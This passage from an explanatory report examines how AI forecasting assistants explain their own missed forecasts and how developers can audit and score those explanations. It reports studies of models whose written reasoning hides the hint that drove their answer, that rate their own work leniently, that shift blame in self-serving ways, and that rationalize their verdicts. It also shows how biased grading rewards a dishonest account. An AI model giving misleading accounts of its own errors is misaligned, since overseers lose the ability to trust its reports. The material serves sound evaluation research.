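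This advantage on wrong solutions may not carry over to post-mortems of missed forecasts. Du and colleagues caution that it may be partly spurious, because the step that matters in a wrong solution is often just the one where the model states its answer, which is easy to spot. A forecast can also miss without containing a mistake.

Another of their experiments resembles the central bank example, with a hint in place of the market odds. They asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal disputes, and in one version they added a hint that favoured a particular answer. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that mattered. With it, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained such a step. The hint had mostly determined the answer before the model wrote its reasoning. If market odds have the same effect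 on a forecaster, its reasoning may be written to fit a number it already had.

### Asking for the deciding questions in advance

A developer might try to avoid these problems by asking the model beforehand what its forecast will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question on which a model takes different sides across repeated forecasts, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For example, repeated forecasts of whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy might give different weight to a rival airline's collapse.

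The researchers collected nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 Metaculus questions. A model compared pairs of forecasts and listed the questions on which they differed. A model that hadn't seen the forecasts listed the questions on which it expected them to differ. The researchers drew 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the share of groups that contained questions from both lists.

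This share needs a baseline, because a question that nobody else raised forms a group of its own and can't match anything. So Reber and colleagues kept the groups as they were, shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from, and counted again.

| | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Groups containing both predicted and actual cruxes | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| The same after shuffling | 39.2% | 70.9% |
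| Actual cruxes that one saved forecast covered | 28.6% | 82.9% |
| The same after shuffling | 37.8% | 79.6% |

The predictions matched less often than the shuffle in both sets. Shuffling gives the overlap to expect if both lists had come from the same source, so a much lower overlap means that the lists were about different things. It doesn't mean that the model would have done better by naming questions at random. Before Iowa State's game against Kentucky, for example, the model expected its forecasts to differ over free throws, but one thing they actually differed over was how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

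Some of the gap came from vague questions. When the researchers asked for more specific questions about the basketball games, the gap shrank from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%.

Reading a single saved forecast worked better than prediction but was still incomplete. For basketball, it covered 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts. On Metaculus, it did about as well as the shuffle, but the groups there were so broad that the test could hardly have detected a shortfall.

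The predicting model was at a disadvantage on Metaculus because it saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so it couldn't have named facts that only a search would find. The basketball test avoids this problem because the model had all the scouting reports used in the forecasts. Most of the models were small, and a second set of predictions changed the Metaculus gap by about ten points. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so the missed ones may have been trivial.

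For a post-mortem, the definition of a crux is a bigger problem than any of these limits. A crux is something on which the forecasts differ, but something they all share may have caused the miss. If the assistant copied the market odds in every run, the odds would never appear as a crux, even though they decided the forecast. Comparing many runs can help explain why the forecasts vary, but finding an error common to all of them requires changing the input.

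### Using saved reasoning in a post-mortem

Saved reasoning still contains useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models predicted another model's behaviour better when they read its explanations. The same was true of written reasoning. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. That is well short of all of them, but explanations unrelated to the model's behaviour would have corrected almost none.

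Saved reasoning is most useful when it contradicts an excuse, as the search summaries that mentioned the Iran ceasefire could. It can also expose a misreading. If the assistant wrote on 1 June that the governor had promised a June cut, anyone can check that against the speech, but the check won't show how much the misreading moved the forecast.

An omission from the written reasoning is much weaker evidence of what moved the forecast than a mention is. The reasoning may leave out the market odds because they had no influence, or because they had so much that there was nothing to discuss. Leading general models also sometimes follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. An assistant therefore doesn't have grounds to rule out the odds as a cause of its error just because its reasoning never mentions them.

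The written reasoning is also a reasonable guide to which sources to test first. *DocTrace* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long documents and records the passages behind each answer. Blanking out the cited passages changed the answer in 82.8% of cases, while blanking out the same number of uncited passages changed it in 9.6%. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, this system has to link its answers to particular passages, so citations in free-form reasoning may be less reliable. A developer with time for only a few reruns should first remove the sources the reasoning cites, then a few uncited ones as a control. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that explanations vary from run to run, as answers do, so the sources cited in one run may not be cited in the next.

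Developers can also collect better evidence by recording the model's immediate forecast before it reasons, which takes little compute. If the assistant forecasts 80% immediately and 80% again after two pages of reasoning, its post-mortem shouldn't present that reasoning as the source of the number. *LEAP* (2026) describes a forecasting system that, like AuditForecast, uses a formula to combine separate judgements of the evidence. Its model judges each item without seeing the others, which makes it harder for the model to choose weights that fit a number it has already reached.

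The assistant in the central bank example could honestly write, from the saved reasoning alone, that it had discussed the inflation figure more than anything else and that nobody had tested whether the figure moved the forecast. It would need to rerun the forecast to test that before writing "The inflation figure misled me."

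## Do AI models judge their own mistakes fairly after the fact?

Suppose a user shows the assistant its saved reasoning and asks whether 80% was a reasonable forecast on 1 June. The assistant may judge the forecast too kindly because it made the forecast itself, or too harshly because it has since learned that the bank waited until July. These two biases need different remedies, and most of the evidence on both comes from tasks other than forecasting.

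### Going easy on their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate work such as software bug fixes, and varied where the work appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own previous message, or in the same message as the rating.

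Software tests showed which fixes worked. When a model judged fixes in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the model had written the fix in its previous message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. The ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones.

Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own turns of the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of forwarding confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just forwarded them itself. Large shifts towards leniency were five to ten times more common than large shifts towards harshness.

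A user who asks "What went wrong?" in the same conversation as the forecast is therefore using the setup that made the models lenient. Copying the forecast into a new conversation takes almost no effort. But these models rated their work before seeing the test results. Once the outcome is known, the assistant can't claim that its forecast came true, so any leniency would have to appear in the cause it gives for the error.

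Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, directly tested how models choose between causes. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed tasks in which either the AI agent or something outside it could be to blame. The other party was a human user in half the records and another AI agent in the rest. Six models each judged every record twice, once as the agent reviewing its own failure and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose between the two causes each time. The table gives some of the results as percentages of records.

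| Model and other party | Blamed the agent only when auditing | Blamed the agent only when reviewing itself | Blamed the agent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, human user | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| GPT-5, human user | 22 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-5.1, another agent | 23 | 3 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, another agent | 31 | 8 | 31 |

A model that was merely inconsistent would change its verdict about equally often in each direction. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and other party, self-serving changes were more common than changes the other way by at least 11 percentage points. The exception was GPT-5.1 with a human user, where the split of five changes to one could easily be due to chance.

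However, the models were playing a role rather than judging their own mistakes, and they may have imitated how people usually act in that role. A further experiment used questions where the true cause was known, with prompts that openly cast the model as a defensive executor or a critical observer. Even then, in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, fewer than half of the changed verdicts moved in the self-serving direction.

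*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested whether models hold other people to a different standard than themselves. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first estimated which of two airline employees, a man and a woman, was the pilot, and both took into account that most pilots are men. Later in the same conversation, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about someone who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on scales from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, compared with medians of 3 to 4 from people in an earlier study.

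Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the models' own estimates allow a kinder interpretation. In a companion experiment, both models estimated in nearly every trial that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, two people who have performed surgery must both be doctors, and it is false that the man is more likely to be one. The low ratings may also express disapproval of sexism. The models never rated their own estimate about the pilot, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a newer model would judge its own forecast.

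### Where the leniency shrinks or disappears

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) showed that AI agents were not shifting blame to others, despite results that strongly suggested it. Six agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, and agents that noticed a problem reported where they thought it had begun. When each step belonged to a different company, agents running GPT-4.1 Mini correctly traced 37.2% of the faults that began in another company, but only 6.1% of those that began in their own.

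However, the agent at the faulty step had already seen the fault in its incoming paperwork, so it naturally pointed further back. Arslan checked this with a version in which one company ran all six steps, leaving no rival to blame. Among agents one step past the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault was. Splitting the chain among three companies hardly changed the figures for the same positions, so the agents' place in the chain explained the gap rather than company loyalty.

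No agent in this experiment had caused a fault, so the experiment doesn't show that agents admit their mistakes. It does show how a fair judge can look biased. A forecasting assistant can see that its search tool returned a bad summary, but it can't see itself giving that summary too much weight. It may blame the tool too often simply because it can see only the tool's errors. To distinguish this from leniency toward itself, a developer would have to show an outsider the same material and compare the verdicts.

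Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used a two-player game about shared risk. Each player chose one of nine locations, where larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and split the gain or loss equally. Each player then stated what share of the credit or blame was theirs. The researchers compared 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, with 764 people who had played the same game.

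| Player | Share of credit claimed after a gain | Share of blame accepted after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent, safer choice | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Person, safer choice | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| AI agent, riskier choice | 0.656 | 0.568 |
| Person, riskier choice | 0.656 | 0.619 |

Overall, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit than blame, and people claimed 0.081 more. Agents that had made the safer choice accepted almost exactly as much blame as credit, while people in that position accepted much less blame than credit. But part of the agents' fairness came from answering "half each" on 74% of the rounds. The agents that had made the riskier choice, and so bore more responsibility, were more self-serving than the people. These results come from one older model, with a personality that the researchers had written into its instructions.

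These findings are compatible if a model's leniency toward its own work depends more on the situation than on a general tendency to favor itself. Leniency is strongest when the model judges work in the same conversation where it produced that work, while merely telling the model that it wrote something has little effect. Leniency also depends on who else could be at fault. GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94% of the cases with a human user but in only 42% of those with another agent, perhaps because training has made it less likely to blame users. A forecasting assistant can seldom blame a user for its errors, but it can blame a statistics office, a search tool or an oil shock, so the figures for two agents are probably the closer analogy.

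### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

People judge decisions by their results even when the result was luck. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a large survey of Americans, repeated a classic experiment in which a surgeon decides to operate on a patient with heart trouble. People rated the decision 1.66 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the operation succeeded, and 0.88 when the patient died. Language models may be even more swayed by results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which knowing the outcome affected models much more than people.

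Li and colleagues found in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that telling a model to disregard the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The instruction closed 91% of the gap in scores between seen and unseen outcomes on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, possibly because elections and wars get so much coverage that a model can't set them aside. Politics and geopolitics are also areas where forecasters often blame unforeseeable shocks for their errors.

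Knowing the outcome makes a shock look foreseeable. Suppose the assistant forecast 80%. One reviewer knows that the bank held off in June and concludes that a careful forecaster would have said 35%. Another reviewer, with the same evidence but no knowledge of the outcome, says 60%. The first reviewer will find an error of 45 percentage points and the second an error of 20, and the 25-point difference comes from knowing the outcome.

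The design in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, could measure hindsight bias in an assistant. Jhang asks a model how likely an outcome is, then reveals an outcome in a separate session and asks what the model would have predicted from the situation alone. Half of these sessions reveal one outcome and half reveal the other. In the central bank example, one copy of the assistant would read that the bank cut in June and another that it didn't, and both would give the forecast a careful forecaster should have made on 1 June. Both copies have the same earlier evidence, so any consistent gap between their answers is hindsight bias. The method works only if the model hasn't already learned the true outcome.

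Hindsight also makes evidence look easier to find than it was. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 medical cases that it could diagnose when it saw all the facts. When the model had to ask for information one piece at a time, its diagnosis after three requests was right in 33.1% of cases. The model also read each completed case, without the official diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model that saw only the top three was right in 73.5% of cases.

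Some forward requests turned up nothing new, so three requests produced only about two facts on average. But when the number of facts was equal, the facts chosen in hindsight still led to the right diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. In 64.6% of cases, six forward requests never turned up the fact that the model later ranked first. In a separate set of cases, a menu of possible requests did no better than free questions, so the difficulty was not in wording the requests.

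In the last version of the central bank example, the assistant had overlooked the minutes of the previous meeting. If it read them in August, it would probably see that they were decisive and say it should have looked. That wouldn't be false, because the minutes were public in May. But the assistant couldn't have known before reading them that they showed most members wanted to wait, so this couldn't have been its reason to look. A fairer test is to have ten forecasters search an archive that stops at 1 June. If nine find the minutes, the assistant's search was poor, but if only one does, the assistant made the same omission as almost everyone else.

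### When the remembered data are a blend

Whether an assistant can fairly blame bad data for an error depends on what the figure was when the assistant read it and what it became after revision. A model's memory is a poor source for either. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past growth rates of US gross domestic product. When they asked for the figure as first published, the answers behaved like a weighted average of about 66% the first figure and 34% the revised one. When they asked for the revised figure, the weights were 41% on the first figure and 59% on the revised one.

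Suppose a statistics office first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.5%. With those weights, the model would recall the first figure as 2.5% and the revised one as 2.9%. The revision would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.4, so a forecaster who really was misled by the first figure would seem to have a weak excuse.

The model was also unreliable about when figures had come out. For a typical past date, it was likely to treat at least one major statistic as already available when it wasn't. If it wrote a post-mortem from memory, it could therefore blame the assistant for ignoring a number that had not yet been published.

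Crane and colleagues studied a 2024 model without web access, and they tested the blending only for gross domestic product. The same model recalled unemployment and consumer prices since 1990 quite precisely. An assistant that saves each figure it reads, with the source and date, doesn't need to recall the figures from memory. Without such a log, the model's word isn't enough to accept or reject the excuse.

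### Taking the blame for bad luck

A model can also judge itself too harshly by inventing a fault, which is as inaccurate as inventing an excuse. If 80% was the right forecast and the event didn't happen, the honest conclusion is that nothing needs to change.

Nakayashiki measured how often this happens in agents that write lessons for themselves. In each of 256 invented tasks, the agent could use either of two tools, and a log of several hundred runs showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model was then given the log, the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

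Across 11 current models, the model in the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note in place of the lesson, it did so 0.4% of the time, although the log and the reported failure were the same. Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure might mean that the tool had broken. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled out a broken tool, the lesson's effect fell from about 18 percentage points to 4.

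The models also varied widely around this average. After such a failure, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. One lesson written by Claude Opus 5.5 is a good template for a forecasting post-mortem. It reads, in part, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

The wording of the request also matters. The standard instruction after a failure asked for recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate of bad choices fell to 7.5%. It fell further, to 3.1%, with a neutral instruction that was the same after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change. Neither worked for Mistral Large 4, which stayed between 15% and 18% under every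 instruction.

"What did you do wrong?" is therefore a bad way to ask for a post-mortem. The assistant might respond by resolving to be more cautious, and start saying 70% when the right probability is 80%. By the earlier formula, that adds (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 to its expected Brier score on every similar question. If it writes lessons only after misses, nothing will prompt it to raise its forecasts again.

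Li, Wu and colleagues warn that forcing a model to argue against its first reaction can produce "groundless self-blame". GPT-5.1 may have shown the same fault when it blamed the agent in 94% of the cases with a human user. It had written those cases itself so that the cause would be unclear, but it may still have made the agent's part more visible.

### An auditor who doesn't know the outcome

An outcome-blind auditor would remove the hindsight. The auditor, either a person or a model in a new session, receives the question, the evidence from 1 June, the forecast and its reasoning, but not the result. The auditor writes down what probability the evidence supported and which items the assistant weighed badly before anyone reveals what the bank did.

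The auditor's verdict is then the same whether the forecast hit or missed. If the auditor's estimate is 78%, the miss was probably bad luck and the assistant made little or no error. If it is 55%, the assistant was overconfident, and would have been just as overconfident if the bank had cut rates in June. The auditor should see hits as well as misses, because an auditor shown only misses can guess the outcome.

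A model can't audit a forecast blind if it learned the outcome in training, so the safest auditor is one whose training ended before the forecast date. For models trained later, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a check in which the model is asked about the outcome, given a date but no evidence, and allowed to answer "unknown". Asked this way whether Amazon's capital spending rose or fell in the third quarter of 2020, one model assigned a probability of about 97% to a rise, which was correct. A model that answers the central bank question that confidently can't serve as a blind auditor. One that answers "unknown" may still have information it doesn't report, as the models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* did.

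Search can leak the outcome too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, estimates that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. These leaks didn't materially change the system's measured accuracy. But an auditor who read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks were independent, and a single headline about the July cut would reveal the outcome. Saved search results avoid this, as they do with reruns. Whoever assembles the evidence must not know the outcome either, or they will include the minutes because the minutes turned out to matter.

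The auditor should also begin without reading the assistant's own post-mortem. In Arslan's supply chain, a separate model read the agents' reports and tried to locate the fault. When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. After Arslan deleted the clause in which each agent named the suspected origin of the fault, but kept the agent's observations, the auditor found the right step 45.2% of the time. Stronger auditors were vulnerable too, with Claude Sonnet 5 going from 13.5% to 52.5% on the same kind of case.

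Deleting the clause lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had been right. A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by first asking the auditor for a verdict without the assistant's explanation, then showing the explanation and recording whether the auditor changes its verdict.

A blind auditor can't determine whether the oil price delayed the cut, or whether the officials who resolved the question applied its rules correctly, because both judgments require knowing the outcome. Someone can add those findings after the result is known, as long as the blind verdict stays on record unchanged. The auditor's 55% is also a forecast, with errors of its own, and none of these studies tested a blind auditor on missed forecasts. But a developer can compute Brier scores for the auditor's probabilities, as for any other forecaster's. If those scores are no better than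 the assistant's over a few hundred questions, the developer has little reason to prefer the auditor's probability when the two disagree.

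## How should an account of an error be scored?

A developer who wants honest post-mortems must be able to distinguish them from dishonest ones, possibly for thousands of missed forecasts at a time. Suppose the assistant writes two accounts of its June forecast. In the first it blames the inflation figure, and in the second it blames mainly the minutes it overlooked. Reruns confirmed that the figure moved the forecast by 5 percentage points and that the minutes would have moved it by 30, so the second account is much closer to the truth.

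The developer could have a judge rate how sound each account seems, compare the accounts with the reruns, ask the assistant for probabilities instead of a verdict, or wait to see whether the assistant's lessons improve its later forecasts. Not all of these methods would reliably rank the second account first.

### Asking a judge how sound it reads

The cheapest method is to have another language model grade the account. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) did this for forecasts on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each forecaster's written reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how well it chose sources, used the evidence in them, combined that evidence, matched the final probability, and recognized uncertainty.

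The marks do contain some information about quality. Of the five models that Yang and colleagues compare in detail, GPT-5 had the best average mark (3.88) and the best Brier score, and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both. People also graded 170 of the forecasts with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's marks or the models' names. Their marks differed from the judge's by about 0.4 points on average. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' average marks all lay between 2.1 and 4.1, and two careless graders who mostly gave 3s and 4s would also seldom be far apart.

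A bigger problem is that the people and the judge read the same text. Their agreement suggests that the judge grades much as a person would, but neither had evidence of what had produced the forecast. Yang and colleagues asked the models to set out their reasoning in a fixed structure so that the judge could grade it. This did not significantly change the models' Brier scores, and the researchers suggest that the structured reasoning served mainly as a summary. A well-organized summary can earn high marks whether or not it describes how the model reached its forecast.

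The same rubric would probably give a high score to the post-mortem that attributes the error to the inflation figure. That account cites an official source, reports the revision correctly, explains why a low figure made a cut look more likely, and can add a sentence about uncertainty. But the rubric has no criterion for whether the forecast would have been different without the figure.

Judges also become more lenient when a claim comes with a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, and 29.7% when the same answers came with a short, ordinary justification. They also rejected fewer of the right answers, so the explanations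 made them more likely to accept answers in general, with no clear average change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

Arguments written with deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain justifications. A sincere rationalization may therefore mislead a judge as effectively as a deliberate attempt to deceive. Empty text in the form of an explanation didn't make the judges more lenient, which suggests they were responding to the apparent support for the answer.

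Judging images is a different task from judging post-mortems, and the effect varied among judges. The drop averaged about 20 points for the open models but was generally smaller for the proprietary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations. But judging the images was easier in one respect, because the image contained the evidence, whereas a judge who reads a post-mortem without any reruns has nothing comparable to check it against.

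Asking the judge to justify its marks is a weak safeguard. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that model judges frequently rationalized their verdicts when researchers altered the labels on the material, though it tested only judgments of summaries. Judges are more useful for narrow questions they can check against the record, such as whether the saved search results contain the figure the account cites.

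### Checking the named causes against reruns

Counterfactual reruns provide the evidence that the judge lacks by showing which candidate causes changed the forecast. An account can then be scored on its omission rate, which is the share of the real causes it fails to name, and its false attribution rate, which is the share of the other candidates it names as causes.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to models that answer factual questions after a user has suggested an answer. If a model gives the suggested answer, the researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model repeats that answer at most once, and as not influential if it repeats it three or four times. They exclude cases where it repeats the answer twice as too unstable to label. A suggestion that the model didn't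 follow counts as not influential.

They combine the two error rates into one number:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false attribution rate) / 2.

An account that names every candidate cause omits nothing but has a false attribution rate of 1, so it scores 1 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. An account that names nothing also scores 0.5, because it has an omission rate of 1 and no false attributions. Naming causes at random scores 0.5 on average. Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, can reward naming nothing. If only 10 of 100 candidate causes had moved the forecasts, an assistant that never named a cause would be right 90% of the time.

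A score needs both rates because a model can seem candid by crediting most suggestions, whether or not they influenced it. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the suggestions that had influenced it but also credited 65% of those that had made no difference, so its balanced accuracy is only 0.53. GPT-5.5 acknowledged fewer of the influential suggestions (55%) but falsely credited only 23% of the others, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

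A model can still do well on this measure without knowing what influenced it. Zhou and colleagues tried a rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, which anyone can check by comparing the two. The rule scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion has swayed them. Among only the answers that matched, it scored 0.5, because it credited the suggestion every time.

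A forecasting assistant could use a similar trick by blaming the market odds whenever its forecast was close to them. To catch this, a developer should also score the close forecasts separately. Some will be close because the assistant copied the market, and others because it reached a similar number independently. Only an assistant that can tell these two cases apart will score above 0.5.

The scores also depend on which candidate causes the developer lists. Suppose that one cause moved the forecast, four others were plausible but had no effect, and the account cites all five. Its false attribution rate is 100% and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If the developer adds 15 absurd candidates that no one would cite, the false attribution rate falls to 4 in 19, or 21%, and the balanced accuracy rises to 0.89, though the account is no better. Overlapping candidates cause the opposite problem, because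 an account that correctly cites the governor's speech will look false if the developer deletes only one of the two reports of it.

### Scoring the size of each cause

Balanced accuracy gives a cause that moved the forecast by 5 points the same weight as one that moved it by 30, as long as both count as causes. If the inflation figure and the minutes both count, an account that names only the figure, the smaller cause, includes half of the causes but leaves most of the error unexplained.

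An account can avoid this by stating how many points each cause contributed. The table below shows scores for five possible accounts of the June forecast. Each score is the sum of the squared differences between the claimed and measured effects, so lower is better. The measured effects are 5 points for the figure and 30 for the minutes.

| Account | Points claimed for the figure | Points claimed for the minutes | Score |
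|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the figure | 25 | 0 | 20² + 30² = 1,300 |
| Blames mainly the minutes | 10 | 25 | 5² + 5² = 50 |
| Blames both equally | 17.5 | 17.5 | 12.5² + 12.5² = 312.5 |
| Names no cause | 0 | 0 | 5² + 30² = 925 |
| Is right about the figure but leaves out the minutes | 5 | 0 | 0² + 30² = 900 |

The excuse scores worse than no explanation, which is what a developer should want. The last account contains nothing false, and it would get a perfect score of 0 if the developer checked only the causes the assistant named. The list of causes therefore has to come from someone other than the assistant.

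Blaming both causes equally takes no insight but scores much better than the excuse. An assistant could also learn a stock answer, such as 10 points for bad data and 25 for overlooked evidence, which would score well if most misses were like this one. A developer can detect stock answers by scoring each account against the reruns for a different miss. If the accounts score about as well on other misses as on their own, they contain little information about any particular forecast.

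These scores need precise measurements. If the assistant's forecasts varied from run to run with a standard deviation of four points, measuring each effect from a single pair of runs would add about 32 to the score for each cause. A perfect account would then average about 64, which is worse than the 50 that the second account gets when the measurements are exact. Ten runs of each version would cut the added noise to about 6 in total, but scoring one miss with two candidate causes would then take 30 runs. A developer with thousands of misses could score a random sample, chosen after the assistant has written all its accounts so that it can't take more care over the accounts that will be scored.

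### Asking for probabilities

An assistant may have good reason to suspect a cause of an error but not enough to assert it. The developer can allow for this by turning each suspected cause in the post-mortem into a question that rerunning the forecast will answer, such as "Would the forecast have been at least ten points lower if the assistant had read the minutes?" The assistant gives a probability, and the developer scores it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

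The Brier score penalizes false certainty in explanations of errors, as it does in ordinary forecasts. If two assistants are right equally often, one that says the minutes were probably to blame should therefore score better over many misses than one that is always certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest answer scores best only if the labels are sound, because the rule compares the stated probability with the grader's label, not with the true cause. If the labels are biased, the assistant scores best by predicting the biased label.

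Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the minutes mattered more than the inflation figure. The labels come from a judge that is always right when the figure mattered more, but that falls for the excuse in half of the cases where the minutes did. The chance that the judge will name the minutes is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. If the assistant honestly says 90%, its expected Brier score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45.

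If the assistant reports 45%, its expected score is 0.25. It gets its highest expected score by reporting that the figure was probably the main cause, even though it believes this is false.

Mistakes do less harm when they are equally likely in both directions. If the judge were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the best-scoring answer would be 82%, which is too cautious but still points to the minutes. Avoiding systematic bias in the labels is therefore more important than eliminating every error. Labels from reruns suit this method better than a judge's opinion because a fluent excuse doesn't change the forecaster's output when it runs again. However, reruns can't test claims of bad luck, which have to be checked against the assistant's long record.

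An assistant can also score fairly well by learning how often each kind of cause occurs. If overlooked evidence matters in 70% of misses, saying 70% every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Those answers are honest, but they don't help explain any particular miss. A developer should check whether the assistant scores below 0.21.

### Do the lessons improve later forecasts?

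Some developers may care less about the June forecast than about the next one. They could judge a post-mortem good if its lessons improve later forecasts. To test this, they would need only more questions that resolve, not a label for the cause of the error.

ForecastCompass is an example of this approach. It compares its saved reasoning with a second attempt made after the outcome is known, and stores lessons from the comparison. Chang and colleagues sort these lessons by type of question. Some cover which factors to check and which signals tend to mislead, and others cover how confident to be when evidence is thin or conflicting. For instance, a useful lesson for an app-ranking question is to look at recent movement in the rankings rather than rely on general popularity.

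The system was tested over four weeks on live questions from two benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX. The table gives average Brier scores for GPT-5-mini with different kinds of memory. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice the usual score.

| Memory | Prophet Arena | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.241 |
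| General reflections on past forecasts | 0.150 | 0.203 |
| General reflections that also draw on the second attempt | 0.138 | 0.198 |
| ForecastCompass without weekly revisions | 0.083 | 0.203 |
| ForecastCompass with weekly revisions | 0.075 | 0.187 |

The lessons halved the score on Prophet Arena and cut it by about a fifth on FutureX. Most of the improvement came from the first set of lessons, with weekly revisions contributing about a tenth of the total gain on Prophet Arena and three tenths on FutureX. On FutureX, the score worsened to 0.207 without the lessons on factors and to 0.205 without those on confidence.

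The gain on FutureX is uncertain. When Chang and colleagues pooled the questions from all four weeks, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.044, so the true benefit may be very small. They also used the first week to choose the number of revision rounds. The system still beat the model without memory over six further weeks of FutureX questions, scoring 0.196 against 0.227.

These comparisons show that the memory as a whole was useful, but not which lessons helped, let alone which were true. Chang and colleagues considered testing every revision on held-out questions before accepting it, but decided this would be unreliable because the topics change from week to week. In a trial on FutureX, the number of revision rounds that did best on one week's held-out questions didn't do best the week after.

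Even without changing topics, testing a single lesson takes many questions. Suppose a lesson leads an overconfident assistant to say 70% instead of 80% about events that really have a 65% chance. The part of the expected Brier score that comes from stating the wrong probability falls from 0.0225 to 0.0025, a gain of 0.02 per question. But the gain varies so much with the outcome that a developer would need about 90 unrelated questions of this kind for the expected gain to be twice its standard error. Testing hundreds of lessons this way would be impractical for most assistants.

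### A memory of numbers instead of reasons

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct but tiny test of memory. Its agent starts from a statistical forecast of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route and adjusts it for holidays and other events. Once the actual sales are known, the system checks whether each adjustment helped. If an adjustment increased the error, a model summarizes the lesson in one sentence.

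The model is given what the agent did and why, along with the average original forecast, adjusted forecast and actual sales. These numbers can show that an adjustment was too large, but not why the agent made it that large. The model is also told that the adjustment increased the error and asked for a lesson to guide future adjustments. This discourages it from answering that the adjustment was sensible and the week was unusual.

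To test the memory, Liao and colleagues ran the agent over three ordinary weeks. In the second and third weeks, they ran it once with its memory of earlier results and once with the memory hidden. With the memory, the average error was slightly higher in the second week (13.15% compared with 12.35%) and lower in the third (5.23% compared with 7.96%). Hiding the memory is a good way to isolate its effect, but two weeks on one route can't establish that it helps.

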